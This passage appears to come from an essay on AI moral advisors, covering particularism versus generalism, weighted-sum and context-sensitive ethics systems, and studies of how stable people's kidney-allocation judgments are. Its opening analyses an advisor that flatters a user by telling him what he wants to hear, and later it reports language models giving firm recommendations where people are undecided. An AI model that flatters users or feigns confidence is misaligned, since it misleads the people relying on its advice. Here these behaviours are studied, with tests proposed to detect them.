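An advisor adapts to Owen's considered priorities when it gives weight to what he would still stand by after learning the facts and hearing his sister's side, and gives way to him when it tells him what he wants to hear. Both can produce the same advice in a single conversation, so telling them apart requires changing one thing at a time and seeing how the advisor responds.

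| What changes | If it follows considered priorities | If it gives way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Owen states the opposite opinion without a reason | The advice stays the same | The advice switches |
| Owen mentions that his sister sold the house to pay for their father's care | The advice may turn against him | The advice changes only when new facts help his case |
| His sister asks about the same events, with the same values and facts | Both get the same judgment of the sale | Each hears that the other was wrong |
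| Loyalty would now cost Owen something | Loyalty counts as much as before | Loyalty counts for less |
| Owen uses the advisor for a year | Similar cases bring as much unwelcome advice as before | Unwelcome advice becomes rarer |

The first test is complicated because if Owen says he was right to cut his sister off, that is some evidence of how much he values loyalty, and an adaptive advisor could reasonably take it into account. The fourth test deals with this. An advisor that has really raised its estimate of how much loyalty matters to him will also apply it when a friend needs help moving house on the weekend of Owen's stag party, while one that is flattering him will bring up loyalty only when it excuses him. The year-long test needs many cases because Owen's answers will vary somewhat between occasions.

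None of these tests shows whether a priority is a considered one. To find out, the advisor has to present Owen with the facts and the other side and see what he says, ideally more than once. This is much of what Lara's assistant does, so an advisor that aims to follow people's considered priorities will sometimes have to question them. But if Owen learns why his sister sold the house, imagines the wedding from her side, and a month later still doesn't want her there, then that is his considered view, and an advisor that kept pressing him would be replacing his priorities with its designers'.

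## Whether a fixed rule can capture reasons that change with the case

Owen could examine his priorities thoroughly and find that no single weight for loyalty fits his view. He may think that loyalty counts for a lot when a friend needs help, for nothing when the friend wants him to lie in court, and against standing by a friend who is bullying someone. An advisor that uses a weighted sum gives loyalty the same weight in every case, so it would misrepresent his view even if he chose that weight honestly.

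Philosophers have argued for almost a century about whether general principles can describe reasons that change with the case. Generalists hold that morality depends on an adequate set of such principles, and particularists deny it. The dispute matters for AI advisors because a machine can apply stated principles only if a person or program can state them.

### Duties without a ranking

The British philosopher W. D. Ross started much of this argument. In *What Makes Right Acts Right?* (1930), he held that several features of an act bear on whether it is right, and that no single principle underlies them all. He listed keeping promises, making up for past wrongs, returning favours, justice, doing good to others, improving oneself, and not injuring people.

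He called each of these a prima facie duty. An act that keeps a promise tends to be right for that reason, and would be right if nothing else about it mattered, but whether it is actually right depends on all its morally significant features together. Suppose Ruth did promise her mother that she would not let her die alone. The promise is a reason to fly and the harm from the emissions is a reason not to. Whichever she chooses, the opposing reason still counts for something.

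Ross identified fixed kinds of duty but gave them no fixed ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) explains that he thought the duty not to harm people generally outweighs the duty to do good, and that duties of promise-keeping, reparation and gratitude usually outweigh promoting the general good. But a large enough benefit can reverse any of these priorities.

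In Ross's best-known example, keeping a promise to A would produce 1,000 units of good for A, while breaking it would produce 1,001 for B, to whom nothing was promised. Ross thinks hardly anyone would feel obliged to break the promise for one extra unit, although a much bigger gap could justify it. A utilitarian might reply that broken promises damage trust, so keeping this one does more good overall. Ross answers by raising the benefit to B until breaking the promise does slightly more good, even counting the damage to trust. The utilitarian must then say that the promise should be broken, and Ross doubts that we really think about promises like that.

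A weighted sum could accommodate this much, because a designer could give promises their own weight. It is harder to build in Ross's further claim that no principle leads from the prima facie duties to a verdict on the whole act. He compares this to judging a poem, where nobody works out its overall beauty by reasoning from its particular beauties and defects. People have to study the situation until they reach a "considered opinion", and they always risk being wrong.

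Ross holds that each feature of an act always counts in the same direction. He says that keeping a promise is prima facie right whatever else is true of the act, just as an isosceles triangle has two equal angles whatever its size. In a weighted sum, this would mean that a feature's weight never changes sign, though other features can outweigh it.

### Reasons that change direction

Jonathan Dancy, the philosopher most closely associated with particularism, defends holism about reasons, the view that a feature that is a reason for an act in one case may be no reason, or a reason against it, in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a funny remark. Its being funny is usually a reason to make it, but if the remark would also be offensive, its being funny may be no reason at all, and in some settings it is a reason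 to keep quiet.

Holists distinguish reasons from the conditions that affect them. An enabler is a condition that a reason needs to count, such as an audience that will appreciate the joke. A defeater cancels a reason, an intensifier strengthens it, and an attenuator weakens it. Ruth's reason to fly is that she would be company for her mother. Her mother's wish for company enables that reason, and the fact that her mother is dying intensifies it. If her mother had asked to be left alone, that request would defeat it.

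An outweighed reason still counts for something, unlike a defeated one. If Ruth doesn't visit her mother because of the emissions from the trip, her reason to visit is outweighed, and she may still feel that she owes her mother an apology. If she stays away because her mother asked her to, that reason is defeated, and she has nothing to apologise for.

Dancy argues from holism to particularism. If any feature can change its contribution from case to case, a principle that gives it a fixed contribution will have exceptions, and any principle that happened to have none would be what he calls a "cosmic accident". *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* (2013), a handout from a Harvard philosophy seminar, traces his argument to the more abstract claim that some facts can fully explain why another fact holds without guaranteeing it wherever they occur. Many philosophers assume the opposite.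 On Dancy's view, Ruth's promise could be the whole reason why she ought to go, even though the same promise would not oblige her if her mother had released her from it. The absence of a release allows the promise to work as a reason but is not part of that reason.

Some philosophers reply that the absence of a release *is* part of the reason. On their view, Ruth's full reason is that she promised, her mother has not released her, her mother still wants her there, and so on, and this larger reason always counts the same way. But such a long combination of facts will seldom occur twice, and it is doubtful that anyone acts on it, since Ruth books the flight because she promised.

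### The flight under three models

Shelly Kagan's *The Additive Fallacy* (1988) makes a related point about how moral reasons combine. Philosophers often test whether a feature matters by comparing two cases that differ only in that feature. If the feature makes no difference in that pair, they conclude that it never matters. Kagan objected that this assumes each feature adds or subtracts a separate amount. Killing someone is usually much worse than failing to save him. But if he is attacking you, killing him in self-defence may be no worse than failing to pull him out of a pit he fell into while chasing you. The difference between killing and letting die could still matter in other cases, because self-defence may cancel it here, as multiplying by zero would.

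Ruth's flight shows what follows for an advisor. Suppose again that a few days together do the family 3 units of good (F) in either season, and that the flight does 5 units of climate harm (C). Here are three ways to score the trip (the weights are invented too):

- **Constant weights:** score = F − C
- **Weights set by a rule:** score = wF − C, where w is 3 if a parent is dying and 1 otherwise
- **Weights that interact:** the same, except that w is −1 if a parent is dying and has asked for no visitors at the end

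| Situation | Constant weights | Weights set by a rule | Weights that interact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Holiday | 3 − 5 = −2 | 3 − 5 = −2 | 3 − 5 = −2 |
| Mother dying | 3 − 5 = −2 | 9 − 5 = +4 | 9 − 5 = +4 |
| Mother dying, wants no visitors | 3 − 5 = −2 | 9 − 5 = +4 | −3 − 5 = −8 |

With constant weights, Ruth can get opposite advice for the holiday and the deathbed only if F or C changes, as when the last visit was worth 9 units. The other two models give opposite advice even when F and C stay the same. They differ from each other only in the last row, where, under the simple rule, Ruth should visit a mother who has asked to be left alone.

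Constant weights still fail if the designer adds a fixed bonus for a dying parent and a fixed penalty for a request to be left alone, even though a bonus of 6 and a penalty of 12 would reproduce the last column exactly. Suppose work has already brought Ruth to her parents' town, so a visit would not harm the climate, and her mother, still healthy, has said she will want no visitors when she is dying. Ruth should obviously visit now and stay away later. Here her mother's dying changes the answer from "go" to "don't go", so the bonus would have to be negative. In the original case, with no such request, it changed the answer from "don't go" to "go", which requires a positive bonus, and no fixed bonus can be both.

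The weights can still be constant if F measures the good that the visit would do given all the circumstances. F is then 3 for the holiday, 9 for the deathbed and −3 if her mother wants to be alone, and F − C gives the right advice every time, including when Ruth is already in town. But this moves the interaction from the weights into the estimate of F, and whoever or whatever makes that estimate has to know how the request changes the value of a visit. Savulescu and Maslen's weighted advisor depends on the same kind of estimate when it rates how far each option upholds a value. So constant weights are compatible with holism only if something else adapts to the situation first.

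### Principles that state their own conditions

The interacting model is a fixed rule that fits on one line, yet it makes the value of a visit rise, fall and change direction with the circumstances. The same idea is central to Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge's 2005 reply to Dancy. Holism requires only that a feature's contribution varies, and a principle can specify how. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they find such a principle in Kant, usually regarded as the standard example of a generalist. On their reading, the fact that an act would make someone happy counts in its favour when the happiness is consistent with Kant's moral law, and counts for nothing otherwise.

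They also answer the objection that such principles would be accidental. If being good simply were being a pleasure without malice, the principle that pleasure counts in favour of something unless it is malicious would follow from what goodness is.

This reply seems right as far as it goes. To get from holism to particularism, Dancy also needs the premise that the list of conditions never ends. The ease of adding a few exceptions makes this premise easy to believe, but it doesn't show that there are infinitely many. For instance, her mother's request might not count if she made it while confused, or if she has since asked for Ruth by name, unless she was confused then too.

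McKeever and Ridge argue that the list does end. Some people judge well even in situations they have never met, and McKeever and Ridge think this would be hard to explain unless only a finite number of considerations can be reasons and a finite number of conditions affect them in regular ways. A wise person, on this view, has grasped these regularities without necessarily being able to state them. Critics reply that people often gain knowledge in other fields without principles, and that the argument assumes people are wiser than they are. Practical wisdom might be a skill that works in a wide range of cases but fails in utterly novel ones. This is a more modest assumption than perfect reliability, and it leaves the dispute open.

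John McDowell reaches a conclusion similar to Dancy's by considering the nature of virtue. He says a person knows what to do "not by applying universal principles, but by being a certain kind of person". Upbringing and experience shape what such a person notices, so a kind host sees that a guest wants to leave before anyone has said so. Principles can't replace this ability, because a rule such as "be considerate" is useless to someone who can't tell what is considerate. A second rule about how to apply the first wouldn't help, because they would need to know how to apply that one too.

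Generalists point out that people also immediately see that a sentence is ungrammatical, even though grammar has rules. The argument may also prove more than McDowell's followers want, because if understanding a concept always goes beyond rules, this is as true of "chair" as of "considerate", and morality is not special in this respect. This matters for machines because they learned to recognise chairs in photographs from examples, although nobody had managed to write down adequate rules.

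### What particularists deny

There are three separate claims here: that some function from facts to moral verdicts exists, that someone could state it briefly, and that a learner could pick it up from cases.

Particularists usually accept the first claim. Both sides believe in supervenience, the principle that two situations can't differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way. If Ruth ought to stay at home in spring and ought to fly in autumn, something else in her situation must have changed. An imaginary table listing every possible situation with its verdict would therefore always give the right answer. For a personal advisor, the table would have to include facts about who is deciding, or Ruth and Daniel would get the same advice. Neither side counts such a table as a moral principle, because it would be enormous, full of irrelevant detail, and wouldn't help explain why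 anything is right.

Particularists deny the second claim, though not all in the same way. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, McKeever and Ridge reject five versions of particularism in their book *Principled Ethics*. One holds that there is no good reason to think any moral principles are true. Another allows that there are true principles but holds that no finite set of them captures every moral truth. A third holds only that people shouldn't rely on principles. The version closest to the definition used here holds that people can think morally without a suitable supply of principles. Someone could accept this version and still think that a long, untidy set of principles happens to be correct.

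Particularism is compatible with the third claim, and particularists need something like it to explain how anyone becomes wise. Dancy describes the virtuous person as having a "contentless ability" to discern what matters when it matters, and people presumably acquire it through experience. Ross believed in general principles, but he also thought people learn them from cases. He compared this to how a child finds that two matches and two matches make four, then that the same holds for balls, and eventually sees that it must always hold. Similarly, people first see that they should keep particular promises, and only later that any promise gives them some reason to keep it.

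One version of particularism seems to limit what can be learned. The philosopher Selim Berker attributes to particularists the view that no finite expression describes how reasons combine into verdicts. A trained language model is a finite expression, made up of a long list of numbers and instructions for doing arithmetic with them. If the view is correct, no such model could be right in every possible case. But a human brain is finite too, so people have no obvious advantage. Berker also doubts that the view makes sense, because if reasons combine in no expressible way, it is unclear what it means to say that one of them "counts in favour" of an act.

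Even if brief principles always have exceptions, people might decide better by following them. Someone who settles on a principle before her own interests are involved will find it harder to make excuses later. Dancy's remedy for such excuses is to look at the case again, as hard as one can. Generalists find this unrealistic, and Owen's quarrel with his sister suggests why, since he could look at it for years and keep seeing his own side. Particularists answer that principles make people rigid and lead them to force complicated situations into familiar categories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions research from other fields in which rules mostly outperform expert judgment. This gives principles some support, but much of the research concerns predictions, such as clinical ones, that researchers can check against what happened, and nobody can check in the same way whether Ruth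 was right to fly.

### Learning how to rank duties

In the mid-2000s, the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson tried to find a principle for deciding between prima facie duties, something Ross had said was missing. Their program, MedEthEx, dealt with one kind of medical dilemma, in which a patient refuses a treatment and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The program took each case as a set of numbers showing how far each option satisfied or violated three duties: respecting autonomy, avoiding harm and doing good. Given ethicists' verdicts on a handful of cases, it searched for a rule that fitted all of them.

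Under the rule the program found, the health worker should try again if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would cause any harm or seriously fail to do the patient good. This rule is fixed, but it doesn't give the duties constant weights. Harm to the patient counts as a reason to try again only if the decision is less than fully autonomous, so one consideration acts as a condition on another, as McKeever and Ridge said a principle could allow. The program found this rule for three duties and one type of choice, and people had already judged how far each option satisfied each duty.

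The Andersons later extended the method to other fields in a system called GenEth. In *Expected Moral Shortfall for Ethical Competence in Decision-making Models*, Aijaz, Mutharaju and Kumar (2026) count GenEth among systems that are too narrow in their field, their ethical theories or both. Their model returns to a weighted sum, in which the user chooses how much consequences, duties and virtues count, for example 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The context changes how far a score must be from zero before the model classes an act as right or wrong instead of morally grey, but it doesn't change the user's weights. If Ruth's priorities shifted when her mother fell ill, she would have to enter new weights.

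### Splitting a context when judgments diverge

COMETH, a system described in *Morality is Contextual* (Morlat, Nahon and colleagues, 2025), is designed to learn when context makes a difference. The researchers wrote 300 short scenarios about six kinds of act: euthanasia, killing to protect, lying to support someone, lying out of self-interest, stealing, and illegal protest. Each of 101 participants read 50 scenarios and said whether they would blame the person, support them, or remain neutral, so about 17 people judged each scenario.

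The system works in three stages:

1. A language model reduces each scenario to its central act, such as "to steal", and the system groups scenarios that share one.
2. Within each act, the system sorts scenarios into contexts by how people judged them. If the judgments of a new scenario are close enough to those in an existing context, the scenario joins it. If not, the system starts a new context. It merges two contexts that become too similar.
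3. A language model lists features that distinguish the contexts, such as explicit consent in euthanasia cases, and the system learns how strongly each feature points to each context. It can then place a scenario by its features and predict the most common judgment.

In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking towards his barn late at night. About 18% of participants blamed him, 24% were neutral and 59% supported him. In the context where the system placed this scenario, the average figures were 8%, 33% and 59%. To compare two such sets of figures, COMETH uses a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

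divergence = sum of p × log(p ÷ q) over the three answers

Here p is the share of people who gave a particular answer in the new scenario, and q is the same share in the existing context. For the farmer, the result is about 0.06, which is below the 0.12 threshold for starting a new context, so the scenario fits the existing one. The researchers chose that threshold by testing the system on artificial data.

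COMETH doesn't need anyone to list the relevant circumstances in advance. If people blame one theft and excuse another, the system looks for a difference between the cases. A designer who had forgotten that dying parents matter could discover it this way.

COMETH's predictions matched the majority judgment about 60% of the time, compared with about 30% when the same language models answered directly. That comparison makes COMETH look better than it should, because choosing at random among three answers would be right a third of the time. One of the models, Llama 8B, scored between 41% and 64% when asked directly, depending on how the request was worded. All three models were small or mid-sized, and much weaker than those people use in late 2026. COMETH did better on euthanasia and killing to protect than on stealing and protest, where people disagree more. With only 17 judges per scenario,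 some majorities may have been too slim to be worth predicting.

Finding the relevant features is a weak point. In the published example, the system marks the farmer's scenario as involving an "armed attacker", although the scenario mentions only a stranger walking. If a feature like that is wrong, even perfectly learned weights will lead to a bad prediction. Morlat and colleagues attribute much of the variation in their results to the quality of these features.

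COMETH also learns what most people think, so it adapts to situations but not to individuals. To learn Ruth's views the way it learns the survey participants', it would need her judgments on dozens of variations of each kind of choice, and she would have to give much the same answers if asked again.

### Adjusting confidence in ethical theories

Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, let context change the weight given to an entire ethical theory. They start from credences, which are numbers that add up to 1 and measure a person's confidence in each theory, or how many people in a group support it. They argue that the credences people give for simplified dilemmas shouldn't carry over unchanged to real situations. For example, when consequences are hard to predict, a theory that judges acts by their consequences deserves less weight. Rules deserve less weight in a novel situation,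 as when a ban on vehicles in a park would keep out an ambulance.

Szabo and Modgil's main example is a firefighting robot in a hospital under blockade. It can save either a store of insulin in the left room or an unconscious patient in the right room. It starts with a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology (duty-based ethics). The value of the insulin depends on how long the blockade lasts, which the robot doesn't have the time or computing power to predict well. They therefore give utilitarianism a reliability of 0.1 for the left room and set every other reliability to 1.

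The paper gives two ways to apply this adjustment. The first multiplies each credence by the reliability, which gives 0.06 and 0.4, and then scales the results to add up to 1. The credences for the left room become about 0.13 for utilitarianism and 0.87 for deontology. The second takes the smaller of the credence and the reliability, which gives 0.1 and 0.4, or 0.2 and 0.8 after scaling.

The robot then scores each room by multiplying each theory's rating of it by the credence in that theory. Utilitarianism rates the left room 1 and the right room 0, while deontology rates them 0 and 3. With the second method, the left room scores 0.2 and the right room 1.2, so the robot saves the patient. It would also have done so with the original credences, which give scores of 0.6 and 1.2. The example therefore shows how the adjustment works, but not that it improves the decision.

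Szabo and Modgil also prove that, under either method, the adjustment can make the robot choose an option that both of its theories rank lower. Suppose the robot has 0.6 credence in one form of utilitarianism and 0.4 in another. The first rates the left room 1 and the right room 0, and the second rates them 4 and 3, so both rank the left room higher. But in the right room, the second theory relies on a simple rule, "save lives wherever possible", which needs no prediction, so its credence rises to 0.87 for that room only. The left room then scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2, and the right room scores about 0.87 × 3 = 2.61, so the robot goes right.

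This violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires that an option every theory prefers should win. Szabo and Modgil compare the result to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found in every part of a dataset reverses in the whole. In their example, women had higher admission rates than men in each department of a university but a lower rate overall, because more of them applied to departments that were hard to get into. They conclude that the violation isn't really a problem. The comparison explains how the result arises but doesn't justify acting on it. The reversal happens because the robot uses different credences for the two rooms. With any one set of credences for both, the left room would win by exactly 1. An advisor that recommended an option ranked lower by every theory its user believes in would need to justify that recommendation.

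The method also fits Ruth's case less well than it may appear. Its adjustments reflect how far a theory can be trusted in the circumstances, but her mother's dying doesn't make emissions harder to estimate. Szabo and Modgil prove that a suitable context can turn any starting credences into any others, so their formulas could represent her change of priorities. But because the formulas can represent any change, they don't predict hers, and someone has to supply the numbers for each situation.

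Another of their examples suggests that users could explain when their priorities change. Sally is choosing between holidays in Malaga and Lanzarote with the help of an AI assistant. She asks about carbon footprints and then prefers Malaga. The assistant reminds her that she has always cared about good-value hotels, which favours Lanzarote. Sally replies that sustainability matters more this time because she will hardly be in the hotel, and the assistant learns her answer for future use. Nobody has built this assistant, but the exchange gives it the condition under which her priorities change, which a record of her bookings would not. Her principle that cost matters less when she is rarely in the room includes that condition, and she didn't have to think of it until she faced a case where it applied.

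### Whether an uncodifiable morality is beyond machines

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser drew a more pessimistic conclusion in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), a paper about autonomous weapons. They argue that if no list of rules can capture moral judgment, even a sophisticated robot can't replicate it. Moral judgment would then require a further ability, such as seeing certain facts as moral considerations, using moral imagination, having moral experiences, or bringing one's principles and judgments into reflective equilibrium. They hold that robots can't have these abilities even in principle.

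The argument works well against a system like the original weighted advisor, whose designers have to write down which considerations count and how they combine. In *Limitations of Computational Morality*, Richter (2026) similarly objects that designers of rule-based systems in general must decide in advance which principle takes priority, which leaves users no way to discuss whether it should.

The argument applies much less clearly to systems that learn without explicit moral rules. A language model does follow instructions exactly, but they are instructions for multiplying and adding numbers, and none of them is about morality. No one could write out what it has learned about promises as a list of principles. If moral judgment can't be codified, it can't be programmed by hand, but it might still be learned from cases, which is how particularists think people learn it.

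Ross, Dancy and McDowell doubted that anyone could state principles that settle every case. Purves and colleagues could say that any computer program is a code, so a morality that can't be codified can't run on a computer. But that argument uses "codify" in a much stronger sense. Ross, Dancy and McDowell didn't show that no physical process following regular laws could produce good moral judgments, and that claim would be false if the brain is such a process.

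The remaining argument is that machines lack particular abilities. Moral experience may be one, and whether a machine could have it is a separate, unresolved question. But the ability to see facts as moral considerations shows in behaviour, so researchers can test for it by changing the details of a case and checking whether the system treats the mother's request as morally relevant.

Particularists seldom discuss how hard it is to inspect what a system has learned without rules. Ruth can read the rule "family counts triple when a parent is dying" and object to it, but she can't read a language model's parameters. Richter argues that optimisation can train a system towards a given behaviour but gives no way to examine whether the norms behind the training are justified. Systems like COMETH are a compromise, because they learn from cases and show which features they relied on, but they reduce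 each case to a short list.

Purves and colleagues also argue that even a machine that always reached the right decision could not make it for the right reasons. This second argument doesn't depend on codifiability. It is a serious objection to a weapon that chooses its own targets. It matters less for an advisor, because Ruth is the one who gets on the plane, and she can go out of love for her mother however the advisor arrived at its advice. But if she goes only because the advisor told her to, she isn't acting for the right reasons either.

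## How stable and predictable a person's moral priorities are

An advisor can learn less about Ruth's priorities from her choices if she answers the same case differently when she sees it again. The best evidence on how often people do this comes from studies of kidney allocation, in which participants decide which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Each patient is described by a short list of features, so researchers can repeat a case exactly and hide the repeat among dozens of other cases.

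### Repeating the same cases

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, had people judge 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features in a different order. In the larger of the two experiments, with 52 participants analyzed, people gave their usual answer about 99% of the time when one patient was clearly the better choice, and 86 to 88% of the time in the three cases that divided participants. Of the 52 participants, 47 changed at least one answer.

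People changed their answers most when their own weights, which the researchers estimated from all their choices, gave the two patients similar scores. Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes, since people took longer over the answers that broke with their usual choice, in one case 13.7 seconds on average against 9.1. The amount of information doesn't explain them either, because one of the easy cases had as many differences between the patients as the hard ones.

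The researchers also fitted a separate statistical model to each session's answers and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. With one type of model, two sessions by the same person agreed on 83% of pairs on average, while models of two different people agreed on 78%. About 11 of the 17 points of disagreement within a person may come from the method, because when the researchers ran the same test on a simulated participant who followed one rule perfectly, its sessions agreed on only 89% of pairs. Sixty answers are too few to identify a rule precisely. The five-point gap also probably understates how much people differ, because the models of different people drew on all of each person's sessions and so were more precise.

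### Measuring instability in 404 people

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a similar but larger study. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six cases that appeared twice. The patients differed in up to eight features: child dependents, years of life to be gained, years on the waiting list, expected working hours, drinking, past violent crimes, obesity, and the chance of rejecting the kidney.

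In one of the hardest repeated cases, patient A has waited longer, could work more, has no convictions and is a normal weight. Patient B has more children, would gain more years of life, doesn't drink and is slightly less likely to reject the kidney. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the case, and least often when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient.

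To estimate each person's weights, the researchers used a standard model of choice:

log(chance of choosing A ÷ chance of choosing B) = sum of weight × (A's value − B's value) over all features

This is the same weighted sum, but it produces a probability instead of a verdict. Suppose Ruth gives each year of life a weight of 0.1 and each child a weight of 0.5 (the numbers are invented). Patient A would gain ten more years than B, but B has two more children. The difference between their scores is 0.1 × 10 − 0.5 × 2 = 0, so she is equally likely to choose either. If neither patient had children, the difference would be 1 and she would choose A about 73% of the time. According to this model, someone whose weights never change will still change her answers when the scores are close, so a changed answer is weak evidence that her priorities have changed.

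The study measures the two separately. The first measure covers answers to a repeated case:

response stability = times the person gave their more common answer ÷ times they saw the case

Someone who chooses patient A eight times out of ten has a response stability of 0.8, or an instability of 20%. The measure overstates stability when a person saw a case only a few times. Someone who decided by coin toss six times would score about 0.66 on average, because one patient would usually be chosen more often by chance. Guessing would therefore give an instability of about 34%, so the 20% in the hardest cases is closer to guessing than it sounds.

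The second measure compares the models fitted to a person's separate sessions, using their predictions for 10,000 random pairs of patients:

model stability = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two models agree on 80% of pairs and chance alone would produce 50%, model stability is 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 0.6. Model stability fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (a correlation of −0.12).

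People who were less stable on one measure tended to be less stable on the other. Keswani and colleagues split the participants at the median of each measure. On both measures, 147 people were in the more stable half and 153 were in the less stable half. The remaining 104 were in the more stable half on only one. Because the split is at the median, these figures compare participants with each other and don't measure what share of people are unstable.

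These results give some support to the idea that people have steady weights for an advisor to find, rather than constructing their values afresh for each choice. But the sessions spanned only days, and the cases were about strangers, so the study tests whether people repeat themselves when their circumstances stay the same. An advisor for Ruth would also need to know how her priorities change when her circumstances do, such as when a parent falls ill, and that is harder to learn.

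### How instability limits prediction

The researchers then trained a small neural network on each person's answers and tested it on answers they had held back. It made 16 more wrong predictions per hundred for the least stable group than for the most stable. For the least stable group, the predictions also tended to get worse as the training answers got older.

GPT-2, a language model from 2019, was trained on half of everybody's answers, pooled. It showed a smaller gap between the groups, 0.05, but did worse than the personal models for every group. A current model might do better. However, the researchers gave GPT-2 nothing that identified who was answering, and any model would need some information about Ruth and Daniel to tell them apart.

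Some of the error is unavoidable. Suppose Ruth judges 100 pairs of patients. In 60 easy cases she gives her usual answer 99% of the time, and in 40 hard ones she gives it 80% of the time. A predictor that somehow knew her usual answer to every case would expect to get this many right:

60 × 0.99 + 40 × 0.80 = 91.4

No predictor given only the patients' descriptions can exceed this cap. To do better, it would need information about what was different when Ruth departed from her usual answer, such as her mood or the case she had just read. If she were evenly split on the hard cases, the cap would fall to 79.4.

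A perfect copy of Ruth, wavering as often as she does, would match only about 86% of her answers, because the two would often waver at different times. A score of 80% might therefore be poor for a model of a very steady person but nearly perfect for a model of an unsteady one. To account for this, some researchers divide a model's accuracy by the rate at which people reproduce their own answers.

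The cap matters less for advice than for prediction. If Ruth favours the patient with more children four times out of five, an advisor that always follows her usual answer will mispredict her one time in five. It may be more useful to her as a result, since Giubilini and Savulescu wanted an advisor that would correct lapses. But when her answers split evenly, she has no usual answer to follow, and the advisor would do better to tell her that the case is close by her own standards.

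### Fatigue or a change of mind

The people with the steadiest answers changed in one way, relying more and more over the sessions on the single feature that mattered most to them. They may have been getting tired and turned to comparing one number because it is easier than comparing eight. Or they may have worked out, after a few hundred cases, what they cared about.

If people were tired, an advisor should rely more on their early answers as a guide to their priorities, but if they were learning, it should rely more on their late ones. Keswani and colleagues could not tell which had happened, because both would produce the same choices. The least stable group is just as hard to interpret. These people kept changing how much each feature counted, and they answered faster than others whose answers were also unstable. They may have been careless, or they may have judged each case separately.

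Collecting more choices of the same kind wouldn't help, and the researchers conclude that an AI system also needs people's reasons. Similarly, Alex's calendar showed that she was visiting her parents less often, but not why. An advisor could let the person rest and then repeat the early cases. Someone who had been tired would probably go back to using several features, while someone who had changed her mind would not. The advisor could also show the person both sets of answers and ask which she stands by.

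Instability also affects which questions an advisor should ask. In active learning, a system uses the answers so far to pick the next question it expects to reveal the most. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, tested this on simulated people. When the simulated people gave each feature of a case a fixed weight and wavered only in close cases, the better of two active methods learned faster than one that asked questions at random. When the weights varied from answer to answer, the better method kept that advantage only if the variation was small. When the simulated people replaced their priorities partway through and there were many features to consider, both active methods did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse, because they had chosen questions using answers that no longer reflected those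 people's priorities.

### How people explain their choices

Interviews show some of what the statistics miss. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) asked 20 members of the American public to imagine sitting on a hospital committee and to explain aloud who should get a kidney. Two of the study's three patient comparisons came from Boerstler and colleagues' hard cases.

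Half of the participants used thresholds or other rules that don't give every unit of a feature the same weight. One cared whether a patient had children but not how many, because losing a parent would be terrible whether there was one child or two. Others counted time on the waiting list only once it reached about five years, having heard that people on dialysis live five to ten years on average. Two thought that children mattered only if the children, or the patient, were young. Another gave waiting time more weight in one comparison than in the previous one because the patients were more similar in everything else.

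A weighted sum describes people like these poorly because it assumes that each feature adds a separate amount, which Kagan calls the additive fallacy. For the first participant, the difference between no children and one matters a lot, and the difference between one and two doesn't matter at all. A model that gives each extra child the same weight will underestimate the first difference and overestimate the second, so her choices will seem erratic even though she is following a simple rule. Some of the prediction error that looks like human inconsistency may therefore come from using the wrong kind of model, but that can't explain why people change their answers to identical cases.

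Missing information might explain some of those changes. Six of the 20 participants were unsure of their judgments, and some said they needed to know more about the patients. A person who pictures a patient's children as toddlers one day and as teenagers another may reasonably give different answers to what the researchers count as the same case. Four others changed their minds about whether a feature mattered at all while explaining their view of it. An advisor that asked follow-up questions could detect both kinds of change.

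Many participants said that adding up weighted features most closely described what they did, but they could say only which features mattered more, not by how much. This would make it hard to supply the exact weights that Savulescu and Maslen's design needs. The study was small, and the reasons people give may not be their actual reasons. Still, 17 of the 20 participants wanted AI to have only a cautious role in such decisions, under substantial human oversight.

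### Language models and the same patients

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave similar choices to nine language models in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all well behind the models in use in late 2026. When patients differed only in age or only in drinking, the models mostly agreed with the majority of people. They agreed less reliably when patients differed only in number of dependents, and Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to prefer the patient with fewer.

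The models also ranked the features differently from people. Across 28 comparisons, 289 people tended to put youth ahead of light drinking, but they sometimes chose an older patient over a younger one who drank heavily and had had cancer. Several models put light drinking first. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, regardless of the other features.

People chose the less popular patient in 17% of their answers, while the models in that comparison did so in 0.2% to 6% of theirs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the same pattern in research on self-driving car dilemmas, where larger models favor the same options as people do on average, but more strongly and almost deterministically. However, these comparisons set one model against many people, and any one person is also very consistent in easy cases. They show that asking one model repeatedly is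 a poor substitute for asking a population, but not whether the model could advise an individual.

The findings on indecision matter more for an advisor. When Dickerson and colleagues added the option of tossing a coin, people used it in most kinds of case and the models hardly ever did. Further training on people's decisions made the models choose the coin more often, but more than 60% of their tosses were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than three quarters of the cases where the person had tossed the coin. An advisor with this fault would give Ruth a firm recommendation in cases where she has no settled view, and she might mistake its confidence for a reason.

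### Matching a group and matching a person

Suppose 70% of people would give the kidney to patient A and 30% to patient B, and none of them ever wavers. An AI system could match these people in three ways:

| System | Agrees with the majority | Reproduces the 70/30 split | Agrees with a given person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always answers A | Yes | No | 70% of the time |
| Answers A at random 70% of the time | Usually | Yes | 58% of the time |
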